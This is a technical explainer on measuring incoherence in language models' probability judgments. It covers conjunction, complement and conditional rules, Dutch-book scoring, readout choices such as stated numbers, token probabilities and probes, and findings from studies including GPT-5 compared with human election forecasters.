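# Incoherent conjunctive and conditional credences in language models

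## The probability rules, and what a language model's probability is

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. People increasingly ask these models for probabilities, such as the probability that a natural disaster will happen, that a share price will rise, or that a claim in a document is true. The models' answers to related questions are often incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce all of them.

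Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of that stock's recent returns. In one case, which they picked because it was particularly incoherent, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges do not overlap and together make up the wide one, so the third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. The answers don't show which of the three is wrong. Someone allowed to bet against the model at these probabilities could buy a one-dollar ticket on each narrow range, for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a one-dollar ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does. A Dutch book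 is a set of bets like this, made at someone's stated probabilities, that guarantees that person a loss.

When the probabilities a model gives for A, B and "A and B" violate the probability rules, we can ask whether the model tracks A and B separately, with no single internal state that covers both. We can also ask whether an observer could credit the model with any belief about "A and B". Andrews and Sarkar leave both questions open. They stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

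### Four rows and four rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Two propositions A and B can be true or false in four combinations, and a joint distribution gives the probability of each. In the table below, p, q, r and s are any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The last two columns give their values for two fair coins, where A is "the first coin landed heads" and B is "the second coin landed heads".

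| A | B | In general | Two fair coins | Two fair coins, at least one heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | p | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | q | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | true | r | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | false | s | 1/4 | 0 |

The marginal of A is the probability of A regardless of B. It is the sum of the rows where A is true, so P(A) = p + q. Likewise, P(B) = p + r. A and B are both true in only one row, so P(A and B) = p. Among the rows where A is true, P(B given A) is the fraction of the weight where B is also true, which is p/(p + q). The probability rules follow from these formulas by arithmetic.

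- Conjunction rule: P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), because p cannot exceed p + q or p + r.
- Product rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), because (p + q) × p/(p + q) = p.
- Complement rule: P(A) + P(not A) = 1, because (p + q) + (r + s) is the whole table.
- Law of total probability: P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A). The first term comes to p and the second to r, and p + r is P(B). With more than two cases the sum has one term for each case.

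A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one way of filling in the table produces all of them. A table for n propositions has up to 2^n rows, or fewer if logic rules some out. In the stock example, no row has the return in both narrow ranges at once.

Evidence can make independent events dependent, as the coins show. Before anyone learns anything, each marginal is 1/2, the joint probability of two heads is 1/4, and the coins are independent, so learning A leaves the probability of B at 1/2. Suppose a truthful witness who can see both coins is asked whether at least one is heads, and answers yes. This rules out two tails, the last row, and the other three outcomes, which were equally likely, rise to 1/3 each. Each marginal is now 2/3 and the joint is 1/3. P(B given A) is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, which is lower than P(B), so the coins are now dependent. This happens because tails on the first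 coin would now guarantee heads on the second. The law of total probability still gives P(B) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

The same law holds when the cases are hidden and must be inferred. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave models short files of records, including one about whether a textile plant would close. A newspaper had reported that it would not. Given the records, the exact probability that the newspaper was a careful source rather than a careless one was 0.258. The probability that the plant would close was 0.114 if the newspaper was careful and 0.374 if it was careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. A model that gave those probabilities for the parts but 0.40 for closure would be incoherent, and we could tell without knowing whether the plant closed.

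### What two marginals leave open

The conjunction rule caps P(A and B) at the smaller of the two marginals. There is also a floor. P(A) + P(B) − 1 equals (p + q) + (p + r) − (p + q + r + s), which is p − s, and that cannot exceed p. Since p cannot be negative either,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

With both marginals at 2/3, the conjunction can lie anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Three different situations share these marginals.

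| Situation | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins, at least one heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two independent coins, each weighted to land heads 2/3 of the time | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| Two lamps on one switch, which is on 2/3 of the time | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Multiplying the marginals gives the right conjunction only when the propositions are independent. A model that puts 0.67 on A, 0.67 on B and 0.50 on "A and B" breaks no probability rule, even if the tester considers A and B independent. Putting 0.25 or 0.75 on "A and B" would break one. The marginals determine which conjunctions a test can rule out. Two marginals of 0.5 allow any conjunction from 0 to 0.5, while two of 0.9 allow only 0.8 to 0.9.

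The table's four entries must sum to 1, so three well-chosen numbers determine all of them. Once a model has given P(A), P(B) and P(A and B), there is only one coherent answer for "A or B" and, if P(A) is above zero, only one for "B given A".

### Strings and propositions

A language model can break these rules even though it computes a probability distribution, because that distribution is over text. After any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Multiplying the numbers for each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the passage. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the result is a valid probability measure on finite strings, provided that generation eventually stops with probability 1. A conjunction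 rule also holds for strings. A text cannot be more likely to open with "It will rain and" than with "It will rain", because every text with the first opening also has the second.

A valid probability distribution over strings does not guarantee coherent probabilities for the propositions those strings express. Suppose a user asks in one session whether it will rain tomorrow and in another whether it will stay dry, and the model answers 0.9 both times. Each answer comes from a distribution over the tokens that may follow its prompt. Whatever the distributions after the two prompts are, multiplying the token probabilities along each text still gives a valid distribution over strings. The two answers are connected by what the questions mean, not by any axiom of probability applied to strings.

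*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a measured example. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. Exactly one of three labels, including "entailment", applied to each pair. They measured the probability that the reply's first token was "yes", rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 for each question. The average probability of "yes" was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". These add up to 0.53, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

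Training does not directly supply the missing connection. The basic objective rewards a model for giving high probability to each next token in its training text. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that this leaves relations between contexts implicit. The objective contains no term for the rule that a sentence and its negation should get opposite treatment. A model may still learn much of this from the text, since people were trying to make sense when they wrote much of it, but one has to test whether it has.

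Another reason not to read a token probability as a credence is that tokens compete for probability. Richardson and colleagues give the example of "airplane" as a continuation of "A computer is not an" and of "A computer is an". In SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, its probability is 0.0055 after the negative opening and about 0.00003 after the affirmative one. The probability is rightly higher after the negative opening, by a factor of roughly 170, but 0.0055 would be an absurdly low credence for the proposition that a computer is not an airplane. The number is small because there are many things that a computer is not, and they all share a total probability of 1. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", also split the probability that belongs to a single answer. Undoing the split would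 require adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express the concept. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by subtracting the probability of the one string on the answer list from that of the whole set of synonyms, then summing the differences over the answers.

Aboulalaâ describes a token probability of 0.7 as an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. That seems right for raw continuations, but it is less clear for a "yes" after a direct question, or for a model that writes "0.7" when asked for a probability. The written number at least refers to the proposition, regardless of how likely the string "0.7" was. But treating that number as the model's degree of belief requires assuming that the model reports its own uncertainty correctly.

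*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) formally distinguishes a credence, which is a probability over ways the world might be, from the generation distribution, which is how often the model produces each answer when sampled repeatedly. If 12 of 16 samples name the same city, the generation probability of that city is about 0.75. Concluding that the model's credence is also 0.75 requires assuming that the randomness of its output mirrors its uncertainty about the world. An incoherent result may therefore come from incoherent credences or from a readout (the way a probability is taken from the model) that fails to reflect them. A readout can be a token probability, a stated number, or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the model's internal activations.

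### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with each other, and accurate to the extent that they are close to the truth. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Assigning 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails is coherent but inaccurate, while assigning 0.5 to each is both coherent and accurate. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, but coherent probabilities can be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still immune to Dutch books.

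Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over many cases, so about 70% of the claims given 0.7 should be true. It is the usual standard for a model's confidence, but it can miss incoherence. For example, a model could give 0.5 to each of 100 claims, 50 of which are true. It could then give 0.6 to half of the negations and 0.4 to the other half, with 60% of the first group and 40% of the second being true. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

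Neither calibration nor coherence makes a probability informative. Matta and colleagues describe a predictor that gives the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is exactly zero, but it does not separate one question from another. Li and colleagues describe a similar case for coherence, in which a model with three possible labels always answers 1/3 to "is it this one?" and 2/3 to "is it not this one?". Every identity in their test holds, but the answers carry no information about the item. Answers near 1 pass some checks just as easily, since 1 × 1 = 1. A good coherence score should therefore never be reported on its own.

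In practice, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Across the fifteen models of Andrews and Sarkar, the rankings by incoherence and by Brier score (the mean squared gap between probability and outcome) had a correlation of 0.91, although incoherence varied about a hundredfold and Brier scores only from 0.197 to 0.216. Within each of seven models, Potash found that the error of a direct answer tended to grow with the gap between that answer and the value implied by the model's other answers, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is inevitable, because two different values for the same probability cannot both be right. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign when the true answers are unknown. The link with calibration looks weaker, since Matta and colleagues report that common interventions that reduced calibration error left violations of the probability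 rules unchanged.

### Joint and factored representations

A joint representation is an internal state of the model that encodes the full joint distribution, including any dependence between the variables. For the two coins, it would have to encode the probabilities in the table's four rows, or three numbers that determine them.

A factored representation is an internal state that encodes a separate distribution for each part and no dependence between the parts. For the coins after the evidence, it would encode a 2/3 probability of heads for each coin. A model that multiplied these would answer 4/9 for two heads, which is wrong but coherent with the marginals.

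## How to ask for related probabilities and score their incoherence

Suppose a tester asks a model about tomorrow afternoon in Leeds, where A is "it will rain" and B is "the 5 pm train to London will leave late". The model gives 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.35 for "A and B", and 0.50 for B given A. These answers break the conjunction rule, because "A and B" gets a higher probability than B, and the product rule, because 0.40 × 0.50 is 0.20, not 0.35. How large the incoherence looks depends on the score, and what the tester can infer from it about the model's credences depends on how they asked the questions.

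### Choosing the events

The questions should be worded so that the logical relations between events are clear. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges and ask about every combination of one, two or three ranges, which makes 14 events. To negate a question, they change only "falls" to "does not fall". Li and colleagues begin every question with the same paragraph, which defines three labels and states that exactly one applies. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. A tenth question asks which label applies.

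Realistic forecasting questions are harder to control. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) started with questions from forecasting websites and others generated from news articles, then had a language model write related questions. A model can easily write a supposed negation that isn't one. For example, "Will parliament pass the bill by June?" and "Will parliament reject the bill by June?" can both turn out false, so a coherent model may give them probabilities that sum to less than 1. Paleka and colleagues therefore used another model call to discard sets that lacked the intended relation. They also had a model rate how relevant the questions in each set were to one another, to avoid combining unrelated topics, as in the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice production.

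The ten checks include the four basic rules and some combinations of them. For example, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A or B) + P(A and B), and P(A or B) should equal P(A) + P(not A and B). The product rule also extends to three events, so P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) should equal P(A and B and C).

The events should also be ones on which the model could fail. Potash kept only items in which the target and the hidden cases had true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The target's probability also had to differ between the hidden cases by at least 0.10 to 0.15. If it were the same in every case, a model could give the cases any probabilities that summed to 1 and still satisfy the law of total probability.

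### Choosing a readout

The simplest method is to have the model write its probability as a number. This works with closed models and lets the model reason before answering. Andrews and Sarkar request a probability to four decimal places in a fixed format and retry any malformed reply. Without a fixed format, the number can be misread during extraction, and the error can look like incoherence. Some of Potash's models gave their answer first and then an explanation containing other numbers between 0 and 1. After he refined the extraction rules, 125 of the extracted answers from one model changed, and he checked each by hand.

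Stated probabilities are often coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 from Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, saw similar clustering in older Llama and Qwen models. Coarse answers can hide small differences between credences, or exaggerate them when two nearby credences round to different values.

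Reading probabilities from the model's first token gives finer numbers. Li and colleagues take the 100 most probable first tokens, add up the probabilities of all versions of "yes" (ignoring capitals and spaces), do the same for "no", and rescale the two totals. This method requires access to token probabilities and ignores everything the model would write after the first token, including any reasoning. The result can also rest on a small part of the distribution. When Li and colleagues asked whether one of two labels applied, "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the probability in almost 30% of cases. Testers should record this combined probability for each case and repeat the analysis without the cases where it is low.

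The rescaling makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 within one question. The "yes" probabilities for A and "not A" can still add up to something else if the tester asks about them in separate questions, so the complement rule remains a real test in that case.

The choice of readout can reverse the direction of the result. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to more than 1 on average, while those read from first tokens summed to less than 1. For a third readout, the probability of a whole sentence, Orth and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19 with the stated probability of the same claim.

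A probe estimates probabilities from a model's activations instead of its output. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on twelve models to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements concern things that don't exist, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. For each statement, the probe assigns a probability to each class. A probe might pick up information that the model's answers don't express, but it is itself a trained classifier and may have introduced some of the incoherence. The incoherence grew when Dies and colleagues used a simpler probe on the same language models. They call the probe's numbers estimates of the model's support for a claim, rather than direct observations of a credence.

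### Separate sessions or one prompt

When related questions share a prompt, the model can make its answers fit by arithmetic. After writing 0.40 for rain, for example, it can get 0.60 for no rain by subtracting from 1, without considering the weather. A shared prompt therefore tests whether the model can apply the probability rules when it sees all the questions together. Separate sessions, in which the model cannot see its other answers, test whether answers it works out independently fit together. This is more relevant to whether the answers come from one underlying set of credences.

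Andrews and Sarkar use separate sessions as their baseline because different users ask questions separately. When they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. But Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, was no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions together.

The rest of the prompt should stay the same across a set of questions, since answers based on different information need not be coherent with each other. Even irrelevant information can matter. When Andrews and Sarkar showed the model the history of a second stock, its answers about the first stock alone became less coherent. The prompt should also leave out decisions and rewards, because the stakes could influence the probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which studies whether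 a model's choices match its beliefs, asks for each belief in a fresh context that mentions no actions or payoffs.

### Asking for a conditional

P(B given A) is the most difficult of these quantities to ask for, because several natural wordings can measure different things.

The most direct way to ask for a conditional probability is "Given that it rains, what is the probability that the train leaves late?" In their checks, Paleka and colleagues give conditional forecasting questions a third possible outcome, "None", for cases where the condition turns out false. This matches the definition of P(B given A), which uses only the rows of the table where A is true. Orth and colleagues first tell the model to suppose A, then ask how probable B is.

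A tester could also ask for the probability of the sentence "If it rains (A), the train will leave late (B)." In elementary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so its probability is 1 − P(A and not B). With P(A) = 0.40 and P(B given A) = 0.50, it is 0.80. People tend to judge such sentences by P(B given A) and rarely by the logical rule, though their judgments also depend on whether A seems relevant to B.

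A model's rating of "if A, then B" is a poor substitute for P(B given A) in the product rule, because the rating also depends on whether A supports B. Orth and colleagues tested language models on 144 "if" sentences that psychologists had written for an experiment with people. One was "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", and in another the first part was instead that Nicole knows what a computer is. Qwen2.5-72B's ratings, which combine judgments of probability and acceptability, were 0.30 higher on a scale of length 1 when A supported B than when A was irrelevant, after statistical adjustment for P(B given A). Human ratings show a similar effect, so this is hardly a defect in the model.

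A tester can also put A into the context as evidence, for example by adding "It is raining in Leeds" to the prompt and then asking about the train. Because the model might doubt the evidence, Potash introduces it with the words "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following".

But even reliable evidence can convey more than A itself. In the earlier coin example, the witness's answer raised the probability of two heads to 1/3. Suppose instead that the witness looks at one coin at random, sees heads, and reports that at least one coin is heads. The probability of two heads is then 1/2, although the report is the same and still true. Someone who puts A in the context should therefore also say how A was learned.

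"Suppose A" can also mean either learning that A is true or making it true. In one of Potash's examples, 59.8% of the batteries that technicians had charged slowly kept most of their capacity, but the technicians had mostly chosen the better batteries for slow charging. If they had charged every battery slowly, only 52.6% would have kept most of their capacity. The product rule uses the first number, so the question should make clear that we learn A about the world as it is, not that we make A true.

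A conditional probability measured with a probe may need rescaling. Dies and colleagues feed the model statements of the form "Given x, P" and train the probe to label them neither true nor false when x is false. For the Leeds example, a coherent result with P(A) = 0.40 and P(B given A) = 0.50 would be 0.20 true, 0.20 false and 0.60 neither. The probability of "true" is P(A and B), and dividing it by 0.40 gives P(B given A). They deliberately skip this division in their main measure, because they want "neither" to count against a belief, but they allow for it in their coherence test. Using the undivided number in the ordinary product rule would make coherent credences look incoherent.

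### Deviations and log-odds residuals

The simplest score is the deviation from one rule. For the conjunction rule, it is the amount by which P(A and B) exceeds the smaller marginal, or zero if it doesn't:

max(0, P(A and B) − min(P(A), P(B))).

In the Leeds example, this is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. For an equation such as the product rule, the deviation is one side minus the other, which here is 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.15. Over many items, the average absolute deviation measures the size of the incoherence, and the average signed deviation shows whether the deviations tend to be positive or negative.

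A deviation of a given size counts the same anywhere on the probability scale. Paleka and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation miss the complement rule by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. The second pair seems worse, because a probability of 0.89 for the statement implies 0.11 for its negation, eleven times the model's answer.

Log-odds handle this better. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the log-odds residual is

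r = logit(direct answer) − logit(value implied by the other answers).

For the Leeds conjunction, the direct answer is 0.35 and the implied value is 0.20. Their log-odds are −0.62 and −1.39, so the residual is about 0.77, which means the odds in the direct answer are e^0.77, or about 2.15, times the implied odds. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the implied value. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For the two complement pairs above, the absolute residuals are about 0.41 and 2.50, so this score does separate them.

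Potash uses this residual for the law of total probability, where the other answers imply a single value. The conjunction rule gives only a range, so the tester must pick a value within it to compute a residual of this kind.

### The Dutch-book profit

A Dutch-book score uses all the answers at once. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the model's probabilities for n events. Each row j of the truth table is one way things could turn out, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i is true in row j and 0 otherwise. A bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, where a negative stake means selling a ticket instead of buying one. The bettor's profit in row j is the sum over i of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). Andrews and Sarkar define incoherence as the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee:

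profit = max over stakes with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 of the min over rows j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Total stakes are capped at 1 so that the size of the profit is meaningful. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether language models can do Bayesian inference, treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no diagnostic because multiplying every stake by ten also multiplies the profit by ten. In the stock example at the start, the bettor made 3.34 cents on three one-dollar tickets, so the profit per unit staked is 0.0111.

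For the three unconditional Leeds answers, the best plan is to buy half a ticket on B and sell half a ticket on "A and B".

| Outcome | Buy ½ ticket on B at 0.30 | Sell ½ ticket on "A and B" at 0.35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.350 | −0.325 | +0.025 |
| A only | −0.150 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| B only | +0.350 | +0.175 | +0.525 |
| Neither | −0.150 | +0.175 | +0.025 |

The bettor always makes at least 0.025 per unit staked. For larger sets, a computer can find the best stakes by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here we maximise a variable t while requiring the profit in every row to be at least t.

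The profit also equals the smallest ε for which changing each answer by at most ε can make the answers coherent. In the example, raising P(B) to 0.325 and lowering P(A and B) to 0.325 is enough, and no smaller adjustment would close the gap of 0.05. The profit cannot exceed ε because any set of bets priced at the coherent probabilities has an expected profit of zero under the corresponding distribution. Moving each price by at most ε changes the cost of the bets by at most ε times the total stake, which is at most ε. The expected profit at the stated prices is therefore at most ε, and the guaranteed profit cannot be higher. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that some set of bets reaches this limit.

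This lets us read the profit as a distance in probability, which is easier to interpret than winnings from an imaginary bettor. Dies and colleagues also look for the nearest coherent set, but they measure the distance as the root mean square of the changes. At most 0.21% of their pairs of statements were exactly coherent, so nearly every pair would have failed a yes-or-no test. The median change for a typical model was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

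### Bets that the parties call off

We can include a conditional probability by adding a bet that is called off if the condition is false. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) gives the standard terms. In a bet on B given A at price p with stake S, nobody pays if A is false. If A is true, the bettor gains (1 − p)S if B is true and loses pS if B is false.

The model's answer of 0.50 for B given A lets the bettor improve on 0.025. The best plan now has stakes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

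| Outcome | Buy 0.4 of "B given A" at 0.50 | Buy 0.2 of A at 0.40 | Sell 0.4 of "A and B" at 0.35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.20 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.06 |
| A only | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Not A | 0 | −0.08 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The ticket on A compensates for the chance that the conditional bet is called off. The profit is 0.06 whatever happens, and no other plan guarantees more.

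Here the profit no longer equals the largest change in the stated probabilities. A conditional bet has an effect only when A is true, so the profit weights a change in P(B given A) by P(A). If we count that change in full, at least one of the four answers has to move by about 0.076 for the set to be consistent. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) takes this approach, measuring inconsistency by the smallest changes to the stated conditional probabilities that would make them consistent. The betting score is easier to compute, but it gives little weight to errors in conditional probabilities whose conditions are unlikely.

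Adding a question can raise the profit, as it did here, but can never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. So we should compare two models' profits only if both answered the same questions.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A model that gives slightly different answers each time will look incoherent even if its answers are coherent on average. To measure this, Potash asks some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". He models the residual for item i in wording k as

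rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the item's persistent residual and eᵢₖ is wording noise with mean zero and variance σ². The table shows how this works for two fictional items, the first of which is the Leeds conjunction.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Second item | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

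For each item, the variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by two (one less than the number of wordings). The two variances average 0.085, which estimates σ², so the typical wording noise is √0.085, or about 0.29.

The average of the squared means is (0.77² + 0²)/2 = 0.296. This overstates the persistent part, because a mean of three noisy answers still contains noise with variance σ²/3. A perfectly coherent model with σ = 0.5 would still have means of typical size 0.29. We therefore subtract 0.085/3, which leaves 0.268. The square root, 0.52, is the overall persistent residual. If the result of the subtraction is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

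In this example, all the persistent incoherence comes from the Leeds item. The second item's residuals average out, though it would have looked incoherent if the tester had used only the first wording. The persistent residual can also come from a lean that all items share. Potash calculates the lean and the variation between items separately, because a fixed correction could remove only the lean.

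Two items are far too few for a test. Even with many items, the estimate tends to be too high when the true value is close to zero, because the method sets negative results to zero. Potash therefore relies on whether a confidence interval excludes zero. The method also cannot detect a bias that all three wordings share. The wordings are close paraphrases, so "persistent" means only that the incoherence survives small changes in phrasing.

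Li and colleagues estimate noise by repeating identical questions. They calculate P(A) + P(not A) on each of two passes, take the absolute difference, divide it by √2 and average over items. The result is roughly how far the sum would deviate from 1 if the model were coherent apart from this noise. This method measures randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of wording, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would have zero noise by this measure.

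Averaging repeated answers before scoring reduces noise, but the score then describes the average answer instead of the individual ones. The profit from the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the separate profits, because opposite errors can cancel. The separate profits are more relevant to a user who asks only once.

### Pitfalls

Negated questions can be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to probability. "Not contradiction" is close to a double negative, so a model may misread it. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis without such labels. They also replaced the labels "yes" and "no" in one dataset to avoid asking whether "the label is not no". They asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question. As an additional check, a tester can describe the complement without a negation, for example as "either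 Y or Z" when the only options are X, Y and Z.

Answers near 0 or 1 can make a model look coherent when incoherence is measured on the probability scale. If a model gives 0.02 to a statement and 0.99 to its negation, the two sum to 1.01, a deviation of only 0.01. But the second answer implies a probability of 0.01 for the statement, half of what the model gave directly. A more confident model can therefore score better without being more consistent. To address this, Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on questions where the two gave similar probabilities.

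Log-odds have the opposite problem, because they are infinite at 0 and 1. Testers usually clip the answers first, replacing anything below a lower limit or above an upper limit with that limit. Potash clips to 0.01 and 0.99, and 6.6% to 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, were at or beyond those limits. When he moved the limits to 0.001 and 0.999, the average absolute residual of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.37. This sensitivity is a reason to report results for at least two clipping levels, along with the plain deviations.

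A Dutch-book profit is evidence of incoherence only if it is larger than rounding could produce. Rounding to four decimal places moves an answer by at most 0.00005, so it cannot create a profit above 0.00005. If a model rounds to multiples of 0.05, the limit is 0.025, which equals the profit from the three unconditional Leeds answers. Those answers could come from a coherent model that had a credence of 0.325 in both B and "A and B" but rounded the first down to 0.30 and the second up to 0.35. Rounding cannot explain the failure of the product rule. Even if P(A) were 0.425 and P(B given A) were 0.525 before rounding, their product would be only 0.223, while P(A and B) would have to be at least 0.325.

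Finally, a set of events can be incoherent even when every pair in it passes its checks. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three guests coming to dinner, and 0 to any two of them both coming. These answers are coherent for any two guests. But if no two guests can both come, at most one of the three will, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.5. The linear program finds a profit of 1/12 per unit staked. Similarly, Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation usually summed to nearly 1, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. The coherence test of Dies and colleagues takes two statements at a time, so it could miss this kind of incoherence among three or more.

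## What tests of conjunctions and complements have found

### Identities that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths tested four models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The researchers wrote 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics, the economy and technology, such as cities banning fossil-fuel vehicles and a third of new cars being electric. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B and combinations such as "A and B", "B and not A" and "A or B". The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first.

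Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent probabilities. Sums of this kind include:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first kind of sum has as many positive terms as negative ones, the second has one extra positive term, and the third has two. In people's answers, the balanced sums average close to zero, while sums with two extra positive terms deviate from zero about twice as much as sums with one. All four models' answers followed the same pattern.

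We would expect this if the answers tend to be too high. If every answer is 0.1 too high, the errors cancel in the first sum but leave 0.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Zhu and Griffiths explain the excess with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which a prior pulls every estimate towards the middle of the scale. A tester who used only balanced sums would have missed most of the incoherence.

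Checking that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1 may not reveal a bias towards 0.5. For example, credences of 0.2 and 0.8 might become 0.3 and 0.7, which still sum to 1. The bias can be detected with three equally likely outcomes, because raising each probability from 0.33 to 0.40 makes them sum to 1.2.

Within each family, the larger model deviated less, though neither GPT-4 nor the larger LLaMA-2 was fully coherent.

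### GPT-5 and human judges

In 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, 1,451 Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the same questions. For each of 553 participants, they ran one 78-question session in which they told the model to answer as a person of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. They also told it to give its first impressions, as if the result were not yet known. "Not A" here means that the other candidate wins the state.

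| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum of the four conjunctions for two states, which should be 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that exceeded both marginals | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" answers lower than P(A) or P(B) | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the human participants, but its near-perfect complements are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem. The model had access to its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. After giving Trump 68% in Ohio, it could find Biden's 32% by subtraction. The questions about combinations came later, and after seven of them the model no longer had access to any of its single-state answers. This may partly explain why it broke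 the conjunction rule much more often than the complement rule. The human participants also answered the single-state questions together, so comparing GPT-5 with them is fairer than comparing it with models tested in separate sessions.

The choice of states also partly explains why few conjunctions exceeded both marginals. GPT-5's averages imply that it gave Trump about 0.91 in Missouri and 0.30 in Michigan, so a coherent probability for Trump winning both must lie between 0.21 and 0.30. An answer of 0.32 would break the rule, but only one above 0.91 would exceed both marginals. The 18.8% also includes conjunctions that were only one percentage point too high, and most of GPT-5's errors were small.

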